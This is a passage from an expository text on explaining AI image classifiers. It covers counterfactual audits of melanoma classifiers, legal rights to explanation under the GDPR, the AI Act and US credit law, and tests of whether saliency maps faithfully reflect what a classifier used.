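| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on close-ups |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma |
| More hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in close-ups, sometimes towards melanoma in ordinary photographs |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Towards benign for DeepDerm, towards melanoma for Scanoma |
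| Darker surrounding skin in ordinary photographs | Towards melanoma, most often for SIIM-ISIC |

The first two rows are reassuring, since dermatologists also consider the darkness and colours of a lesion. The dermatologists noted a darker lesion more often than any other difference. DeGrave and colleagues found no literature showing that dermatologists commonly use the features in the last three rows. The final row is the most worrying, because SIIM-ISIC was trained only on images of light skin. However, the generators couldn't separate skin tone from lighting, so the pictures don't show whether the classifiers responded to dark skin, shadow or both.

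The audit also explained individual errors. Scanoma called one harmless mark malignant because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. It called another harmless mark malignant partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves. The error rate counts both mistakes equally, but only the second gives a developer something to fix.

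In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the audit, suggests that hair could become a false clue if a training set happened to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. This is only a possible mechanism, and for the close-ups the preprint reports the opposite association.

A heat map would probably have missed most of these features, because colour balance affects the whole picture, and darkness, number of colours and pigment pattern all occupy the same spot.

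### The classifier's reasons or the generator's habits

A generator learns which features go together in its training images, and it may change them together even if the classifier responds to only one. Suppose images of melanomas often include a ruler. A generator making a mark look malignant might also add a ruler, and a dermatologist would then wrongly report that the classifier uses rulers.

To reduce this danger, DeGrave and colleagues changed the method they started from. Its second network compared each generated image with real images that had received the same prediction, which rewarded the generator for copying everything typical of those images. They had the network compare it with all real images instead, so that adding a ruler would bring no benefit unless it affected the classifier. They also compared two generated versions with each other rather than with the original image,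 so that a flaw common to both would not count as a difference. When they retrained the generators from scratch, the same features changed.

For their strongest check, they shifted the colours of all 20,260 close-ups by a fixed formula, without a generator, and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's estimate of malignancy, by as much as 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised Scanoma's, as the generated pictures had suggested. The finding about colour is therefore well supported. The findings about hair and irregular pigment patterns still depend on the generators, because no comparable formula exists for adding those features. The selection of images also matters, because they counted an original only if the generators for all five classifiers had produced usable versions of it, and only 92 of the 889 ordinary photographs met that condition.

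More recent studies have produced much more realistic pictures. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly tell diffusion counterfactuals of the retina from real scans. Realism helps rule out invisible changes, but a generator can draw a realistic retina with five signs of disease when the classifier reacted to only one. The same study suggests showing patients with diabetes how their eyes might look after good or poor control of their blood sugar. That would be a different kind of counterfactual, about what the disease would do to the eye, and a picture made to change a classifier's label isn't evidence about that.

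In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, researchers altered images of tumour tissue to change the predicted probability of MSI, a genetic property of some tumours, and gave the results to three independent classifiers. All three shifted their predictions in the intended direction, so the changes did not work on only one network. But if the generator had added every typical sign of MSI, all the classifiers would have agreed even if each relied on a different sign. Their agreement therefore shows that the images depict MSI, but not which part of the image the first classifier used.

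Tariq, Zia and Ghafoor (2025), in *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers*, change the outputs of filters, the pattern detectors in a network's last image-processing layer. A photograph of a red-winged blackbird kept its label when only 13 filters remained active. Raising the outputs of some other filters changed the label to "bronzed cowbird", and the two that the paper highlights respond most to a red eye and to a bluish tinge on the wing. The method generates no pictures, so an image generator's biases cannot affect the result. However, someone has to work out from example pictures what each filter detects, and the altered outputs may be a combination that no photograph of a bird would produce.

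In the pictures used to train the classifier that labelled the husky "wolf", every wolf is on snow and no husky is. A generator trained on the same pictures might change the snow to grass as well as shorten the muzzle when asked for a "husky" version of the photo. The biologist can't tell from this picture which change mattered, but a developer can make two more versions, one with only the ground changed and one with only the muzzle changed, and run the classifier on both.

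## What an affected person is owed: the argument and the law

A bank may prefer not to explain why it refused an applicant, but whether it is free to stay silent depends on what it owes the applicant. The question of what is owed arises only when a label has consequences for somebody. A biologist doesn't owe a husky an explanation of its label, but a patient or a bank applicant may well have a claim to one, because other people make decisions about them that they can't easily avoid.

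### The moral argument

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that such people have a moral right to reasons. In outline, her argument runs:

1. People have a strong interest in being able to speak up for themselves when an institution makes decisions about them. They need to get errors corrected, contest unfair decisions, and plan so that they do better next time.
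2. If people can't avoid an institution, and others in it have power over them, its decisions are fair and legitimate only if people can do these things.
3. People can't do them without knowing the rules behind a decision and the reasons for those rules.
4. Explanations protect this interest better than other kinds of information.
5. Decision-makers can provide them at a tolerable cost.
6. So decision-makers in such institutions owe people explanations.

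She calls the interest "informed self-advocacy" and also includes in it the ability to have a say in what the rules should be. The second premise applies to private firms as well as the state. Where people need credit to carry out ordinary plans, they can't realistically avoid all lenders, even though nobody forces them to borrow.

The credit case shows why the third premise is plausible. If the bank has recorded a debt of £4,000 as £40,000, the applicant has no particular reason to check that figure until they learn that their debt counted against them. Until then, they may also spend a year improving something the bank ignores.

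The fourth premise is easier to doubt, because a person might only need evidence that something went wrong. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and didn't get any of them. All the employers used personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier. His father filed a discrimination complaint on this evidence, without any explanation from the employers. But his father was a retired lawyer. Most people told they had scored "red" wouldn't know what the test was supposed to measure or whether it was a reasonable way to choose staff, so they couldn't tell whether they had grounds for a complaint.

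### General rules or reasons for one decision

Vredenburgh proposes explanations that are more general than most of those described so far. One kind states the rule and the main reasons in its favour. The other states what people generally have to do to achieve the result the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan. Neither explains how the model reached a particular decision, and she distinguishes her proposal from the counterfactual answers of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell.

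Her best example is an Australian program for finding people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half. The program would assign her $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing and was entitled to benefits, and would calculate that she owed money. Campaigners publicised the method, and people could then correct mistaken debt notices without learning how the program had handled their own file.

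In that case the mistake was in the rule. When the rule is sound but the input is wrong, people need information about their own case, and patients need it from the tumour classifier too. A hospital could truthfully tell a patient that the classifier responds to dense spots with ragged edges, and he still wouldn't know that it had responded to a pen mark in his scan. Vredenburgh does allow for more personal explanations when more depends on correcting mistakes, and medical images seem to be a clear example.

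The patient also has narrower grounds for claiming an explanation than the applicant, because he has no use for advice on getting a better label. He can still ask for a second opinion, but he needs to know what there is to dispute.

### The objection from cost

Vredenburgh describes a dilemma about the cost of explanations. A simple explanation is cheap but may leave out what a person needs, while a detailed one is useless to anyone who can't afford an expert to interpret it. Writing an explanation for each individual would solve this, but an institution would have to collect a lot of information about people and document every decision in detail.

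She answers that institutions need only describe their rules at a high level, and that people should have free experts to help them use the description. Caseworkers in welfare offices already do this. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing. An expert who deals with many people can also notice a pattern of unfair refusals that no single applicant could see.

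She argues that the burden is tolerable because similar legal duties already exist, and cites British guidance that employers should keep records of their reasons for disciplining staff. This is good evidence for organisations that have written rules, but weaker for neural networks, which have none. For these, she suggests building a simpler model with explicit rules and checking whether it gives the same outputs on new inputs. She accepts that for some complicated systems this will produce only a rough and somewhat inaccurate account. In those cases, she thinks an institution shouldn't use the system if its decisions impose serious harm or withhold something people are entitled to, and those people have no chance to understand how to satisfy the rules. A rougher explanation may be enough if the system hands out a benefit.

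### The objections from secrecy and gaming

A lender may object that explaining its model's decisions would reveal a trade secret. Vredenburgh regards legal secrecy as part of the problem and says that a right to explanation gives us reason to revisit it. This follows from her argument but does little to answer the lender's concern that competitors would get a model it paid to develop. A stronger reply is that most explanations reveal much less than the model, and when one would reveal a secret, someone other than the applicant can inspect it. European law takes the second approach, as the case below shows.

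A different worry is that people who know what a bank counts may game it, improving their figures without becoming better borrowers. Suppose the bank counts credit cards because people who hold many default more often. An applicant who learns this can cancel three cards in an afternoon but will be no more likely to repay.

Vredenburgh replies that an institution should tell people what causes the outcome it wants, rather than which stand-ins it measures. Her example is a university ranking that uses sports facilities as a sign of student welfare. Universities will build gyms if they know only the measure, but they may improve students' lives if they know what makes those lives better. This kind of explanation helps the applicant only if the model rewards the real causes. If the bank's model counts cards, someone who becomes a more reliable borrower but keeps all their cards may be refused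 again. The bank then has to either reveal the stand-in and accept some gaming, or give advice that doesn't work.

The risk that people will game the system is not an objection to the other uses of an explanation. An applicant who gets a wrong debt figure corrected isn't cheating, and a patient has nothing to gain from fooling a tumour classifier.

*No right to an explanation*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. It distinguishes several versions of the right, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right to a higher-level explanation. This distinction also matters for Vredenburgh's argument, because someone could accept her premises about fairness and still deny that they support a right to an explanation of each decision. She herself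 warns that an explanation is of little use without a way to appeal, and that making a good less scarce is sometimes better than advising people on how to compete for it.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, had to decide what a company owes a person in this position. A mobile phone company had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman whom the judgment calls CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

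CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting", but the court found that this didn't enable her to understand how the score had come about.

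That decision was final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information. CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, to make the company comply. The city refused because it thought the company had already done enough. So CK took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to work out what exactly the company should hand over and appointed an expert to help. The expert said that CK needed at least:

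- the personal data the company had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example if everyone in one age band counts the same.

The company should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she can check all this.

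The information that Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK, including her score, showed that she had very good credit standing. Yet the assessment that the phone company relied on had found her unable to pay €10 a month. Because the explanation she received did not appear to match the actual decision, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR lets people verify what a company tells them, and what happens when the company claims a trade secret.

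### What the Court decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union held on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure worked and of the result it produced. Whether the GDPR contained such a right had been controversial, as *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes. The regulation's preamble mentions a right to explanation, while Article 15 refers only to information.

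The Court's reasoning resembles Vredenburgh's first premises. People have a right of access so that they can check that their data are correct and that companies process them lawfully. They need it to have data corrected or erased, to object, or to claim compensation. For fully automated decisions, the main purpose is to let people use their rights to give their view of the decision and to contest it. The Court says these rights wouldn't fully protect people who couldn't first understand the reasons for the decision. It says little about planning, which is the part of Vredenburgh's argument that matters most to someone who wants to apply again.

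The Court also held that a company must describe, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't excuse itself by saying that its calculations are too complicated to explain.

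The second item on the expert's list therefore isn't enough on its own, but a company doesn't necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm either. The Court didn't go through the other items one by one, but it separated two things that the list had combined. CK's right to check whether her personal data are correct comes from the general right of access to those data, and she can also demand an explanation of the logic. The Court also held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the assessment used for the refusal differed from the result it had reported to her.

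According to the judgment, the Vienna court could find it clear enough to tell CK "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed eight years earlier. The Court says only that a national court could accept such an explanation. It doesn't say how many variations a company must report or who chooses them.

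Suppose CK's age and address had decided her score. Hearing that she would have got the contract if she had been ten years older or lived in another district wouldn't help her to plan. But it would give her an excellent reason to contest the refusal, and contesting is the purpose the Court puts first.

The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this blanket rule incompatible with the GDPR because an authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. This review largely answers the lender's objection, but CK may have to trust a judge's word that the explanation is accurate.

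These rights apply to decisions "based solely on automated processing". If a radiologist looks at the scan and the classifier's label and then makes the diagnosis herself, the patient probably can't demand an explanation under this provision. He can ask for the personal data the hospital holds about him, which should include the scan and may well include the label, but he can't ask for the reason behind the label.

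### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers decisions in which a person takes part alongside an AI system. An affected person can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. A refused applicant would therefore ask the bank, not the company that built the model.

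The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in Annex III of the Act, except those in one category. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can create exceptions. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a person like CK, refused by a fully automated assessment, would still rely mainly on the GDPR.

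Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness, but medical devices come under a different list, Annex I, as the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. A tumour classifier sold as a medical device therefore appears to fall outside Article 86, even though the Act treats it as high-risk. Article 86 would let a loan applicant ask for the main elements of the decision when a bank's model is wrong, but it would not give a patient the same right when a hospital's classifier is wrong.

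### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the duties were postponed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I.

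The postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 stands in a later chapter.

 

The amended timetable, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't mention Article 86. Going by the wording, the article still falls under the general date and has applied since 2 August 2026.

Two other provisions make it doubtful whether an applicant can use Article 86 yet. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1, which has been postponed. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The omnibus also changed Article 111. If a high-risk system was in service before the postponed date, the Act now applies to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts nearly every credit model in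 use today.

An applicant could reply that the exemption has a different purpose. The preamble to the omnibus says the exemption should give providers, the companies that build the systems, enough time, and discusses designs and certificates. A bank needs neither a new design nor a certificate to tell someone the main elements of a decision. This argument is reasonable, but Article 111 says "operators", not "providers". Until a court or regulator settles the point, a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

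### Principal reasons in the United States

American law has a narrower rule that is easier to use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Vredenburgh cites it as a sign that the law treats credit as something close to an entitlement.

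The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, issued two circulars on how this duty applies to modern models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons for a credit decision. Circular 2023-03 covers the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons for refusal, and warns lenders not to tick a reason that wasn't the real one.

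Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular among the documents withdrawn with it. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the CFPB said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

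The circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing them didn't change lenders' duty to give applicants their principal reasons. NCLC (2025), an organisation of consumer lawyers, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. But the regulator no longer has an official statement rejecting a lender's claim that its neural network is too complicated to yield specific reasons. In the EU, a binding judgment rules out the same excuse.

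### Which questions each law answers

The table compares these duties with the six questions that "why?" can stand for.

| Question | Vredenburgh's moral right | GDPR after the CK judgment | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why this decision at all? | Mostly through the general rule | Yes: which data the company used, and how | Yes: the main elements | Yes: the principal reasons |
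| Why this rather than that? | Not separately | Not separately | Not separately | Only why a refusal and not an approval |
| What would change it? | In general terms | A court may accept this as the explanation | Not mentioned | Not required |
| How sure is it? | No | No | No | No |
| How does the system decide in general? | Yes | In part: the procedure and principles | Only the system's role in the decision | No |
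| Was it right to decide so? | Yes: the reasons for the rule | No, but the person can contest it | No | No |

Article 86 also covers how much of the decision came from the program and how much from a person, which isn't on the list. An applicant may care about this a good deal, since it affects whom they should try to persuade.

A notice that gives the principal reasons for a decision can leave an applicant unable to plan. "Your debt ratio" may be a true and specific reason, but the applicant can't tell from it whether a ratio of 39 or of 20 would have been enough. Explaining what variation in the applicant's data would have changed the result, as the European Court suggests, would supply the number. But like any counterfactual, it could omit the factor that counted most against the applicant, who would therefore be better off with both kinds of explanation.

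None of these laws requires a decision-maker to justify its rule, although Vredenburgh thinks people need that justification to contest a decision. If a bank gives short employment as its reason, the applicant has to find out, alone or with an expert's help, whether short employment predicts anything.

The patient gets the least from the law. The American rule concerns credit, Article 86 leaves out medical devices, and the GDPR's right to an explanation probably doesn't apply when a doctor makes the final decision. In practice he depends on the radiologist. She can tell him what she sees in the scan, but she can't tell him why the classifier labelled it "no tumour" unless she has an explanation that shows what the classifier used.

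## Whether the explanation reports what the classifier used

A radiologist who passes a classifier's explanation on to her patient needs to know whether it accurately describes the classifier's decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what the classifier used. An explanation can answer the right question and be easy to read but still describe something that had no effect on the label.

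### Faithful, plausible and justified

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Suppose the biologist gets a heat map of her husky photograph with the eyes, ears and muzzle brightly coloured. She would have looked at the face herself, so she finds the map convincing. But the classifier chose the label "wolf" because of the snow. The map is plausible but unfaithful, and it leaves her worse off than having no map, because it gives her a reason to trust a wrong label.

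A justification only has to support the label, so the biologist can check it by looking at the animal, but somebody has to investigate the classifier to check whether an explanation is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg say that testers shouldn't ask people to rate how good an explanation is, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. The clinicians who gave the *PulmoX-Net* heat maps high marks were rating how plausible the maps were.

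Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary text program, and the point applies equally to images. Software could highlight the animal whenever the label is right and bare ground whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust labels that come with highlighted ground and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlighted pixels would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its labels.

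Nobody has a list of what a large network used, so testers rely on indirect checks. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, these checks rest on three assumptions: that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, and that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. All three are doubtful for images. The two horse classifiers, for instance, both did very well on the same test photographs, but one used a source tag and the other used the horse and rider.

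### Deleting pixels in order

The most common check is the deletion test. A heat map ranks the parts of an image by importance, so a tester can remove the most important parts first and watch the label's probability. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly.

In the earlier husky photograph with three patches, fur adds 4.0 to both scores, snow adds 2.5 to "wolf" and 0.5 to "husky", and ears add 0.5 to "wolf" and 1.0 to "husky". One map ranks the snow first, then the fur and the ears. The other, the pleasing map, ranks the fur first, then the ears and the snow.

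| Patches removed | Probability of "wolf", snow map | Probability of "wolf", face map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% |
| One | 38% | 82% |
| Two | 38% | 88% |
| All three | 50% | 50% |

Testers usually summarise such a curve by the area under it, which is 0.47 for the snow map and 0.79 for the face map. A lower area is better, so the face map does worse on this test. The insertion test starts with everything masked and uncovers the patches in ranked order. A higher area is better on that test, and the snow map scores 0.81 while the face map scores 0.51.

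The result depends on how the tester sets up the deletion. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists three choices: the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the tester measures the probability of the predicted label or of the correct one. The last choice can reverse the result when the predicted label is wrong. If the tester tracks "husky", the correct label, removing the snow raises its probability from 18% to 62%. The areas are then 0.53 for the snow map and 0.21 for the face map, so the misleading face map scores better.

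*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) avoids this problem by testing only images that the network labelled correctly. This excludes cases like the husky, although people often ask for an explanation because the label is wrong. The paper also removes the least important pixels first, so a higher area is better. Readers who compare its deletion scores with those of other papers could easily read them backwards.

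Both tests have become routine, and some recent papers add a useful control in which the tester removes or restores pixels in random order. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM maps for 200 test images did clearly better than the random order. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a classifier for plant diseases, Grad-CAM and a variant of it scored 0.932 and 0.925 on insertion, only slightly above the random order's 0.902. The paper concludes that the highlighted region is enough to support the decision. That may be true, but almost any pixels seem to have been enough, probably because a leaf fills most of each picture.

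*AgroVisNet* treats insertion as one of the more informative measures for its images. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which studies programs that outline objects, found that insertion ranked methods differently from deletion and tended to favour broad maps. It advises against ranking methods by insertion alone. Insertion curves can also jump for reasons unrelated to the map. In the ladybird photograph that Kelly and Chockler examined, uncovering a few more pixels changed the label to "adolescent newt".

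### Retraining after the pixels are gone

In a deletion test, a label may change because the masked image is unlike the images the network was trained on, rather than because evidence is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 labelled 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, so the first network's accuracy fell mostly because the damaged images were unfamiliar.

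Their test, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), takes this into account:

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each version and measure their accuracy.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss after removing the same number of random pixels.

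Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs. The three basic methods were the plain gradient, which rates each pixel by how fast the score would change with it; Integrated Gradients, which adds up these rates along a path from a black image to the real one; and Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network. Removing the pixels these three methods ranked highest lowered the new networks' accuracy less than removing random pixels did. The three methods also did no better than an edge detector, a filter that doesn't use the network.

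SmoothGrad, which averaged the maps from 15 slightly noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Squaring the values before averaging did help, and the resulting maps performed far better than random ones. All three basic methods had appeared to work in the ordinary deletion test.

ROAR has its own weakness, because the retrained network is not the one that needed explaining. Suppose every wolf in the training pictures has a long muzzle and snow behind it, and the original classifier uses only the snow. A perfect map marks the snow. Once the snow is removed from every picture, a new network can learn the muzzle instead and be just as accurate, so the perfect map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem of redundant information and remove pixels in several stages partly to detect it. A sharp drop in accuracy is good evidence for a map, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence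 against it.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a further bias related to how blurry a map is. The bias also affects ROAD, a later test that fills in the removed pixels more realistically. Some differences between methods may therefore reflect how blurry their maps are rather than how accurate they are.

### Scrambling the network

A check that takes less computation tests only whether the map depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map each time. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds or dogs, so if its map looks the same as the trained network's, the map can't show what the trained network learned.

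In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images. If a heat map of a CT scan looked the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it would explain nothing about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and in the first test their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After scrambling, its values for and against the label no longer matched the originals, but a person could still make out the bird and might have accepted the map as genuine.

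The failed maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector. A method that mainly finds edges could also produce the biologist's pleasing picture. A dog's face has sharp edges around the eyes, nose and ears, while snow is mostly smooth, so the method would mark the face whether the classifier used the face, the snow or nothing sensible.

Passing the test shows little, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong thing. Failing may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. When a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop marked the right object, and its map differed from the one it produced for a random network. Presumably, when a photograph has a single bird in the middle, any method has little else to mark. The test still takes little computation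 and can catch a bad map, and *AgroVisNet* includes it.

### Planting a shortcut

None of these tests has a right answer to compare the map with. Researchers can supply one by training a classifier to depend on something they chose. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to all training images with one particular label.

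To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the mark to images that the network had given some other label, and counted how often the label switched to the planted one. They called a network "spurious" if the label switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every mark and label.

The table shows results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, from which the networks estimated the stage of bone growth. The figures measure how similar two pictures look. The researchers treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

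| Method | Spurious network: its map against a map of the tag alone | Normal network: its map against a map of the tag alone | X-rays without a tag: the two networks' maps against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag when the network used it (first column), but they marked it only somewhat less when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient even matched the tag better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A developer who sees a bright tag on a heat map therefore can't conclude that the classifier relies on it.

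The last column represents a developer who doesn't suspect the tag and happens to look at X-rays without one, so the maps can't mark it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this situation. For three of the methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar, but that would hardly help a developer, who has only one network and no clean copy for comparison.

The blurred background was harder still to detect, and the heat maps didn't reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew it was there. Concept activation vectors detected the tag and the stripes if someone thought to test for them, but they didn't detect the blur.

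The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Half the groups were warned about possible shortcuts. These are the median answers for the classifier that relied on one:

| What people saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
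| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the classifier. Without a warning, the explanations moved the typical answer from "probably" to undecided, a 3. People who saw heat maps or concept scores did distinguish between the two classifiers, because they gave the normal one a 4. People who saw influential training images gave both classifiers a 3, so those images only made them more cautious.

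*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure that applies to every kind of explanation when nobody knows the shortcut, and its subtitle claims that some explanations "may be effective" in that case. Heat maps have led researchers to the source tags on the horse photographs and the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays, but those marks were visible in the images the researchers examined.

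### A proof about two popular methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for a large family of methods, no way of reading the output can solve the problem, whereas failures in experiments might only mean that a better method is needed. The family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method that divides a score among the features by comparing many combinations of them.

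These methods are complete, which means that the contributions of all features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

Here Φ<sub>j</sub> is the contribution of feature *j*, *f* is the model, *x* is the input and μ is the baseline. The methods are also linear, so if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone.

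Both properties sound desirable, but together they can hide what the user wants to know. Suppose a patch of snow has a brightness of 200, the baseline is black, and three classifiers each add a different function of this brightness to the "wolf" score:

| Brightness | Added by classifier A | Added by classifier B | Added by classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
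| 190 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 200 (photograph) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Any complete and linear method gives the patch a contribution of 2.0 in all three cases. But if the snow were slightly darker, A's "wolf" score would fall, B's would stay the same and C's would rise. Someone who knows only the 2.0 can't tell which of these would happen.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours of a model near an input, such as "the score responds to this pixel" and "it doesn't", and has only the contributions to go by. Let the sensitivity and the specificity be the chances of recognising the first and the second behaviour correctly, each in the worst case. Then

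$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss, with 50% for each, already reaches this limit. The proof needs two assumptions besides completeness and linearity:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user asks about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

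The result concerns the worst case over all models in the family, so trained networks might be easier to explain. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image datasets. They used five explanation methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all five methods were close to guessing on images.

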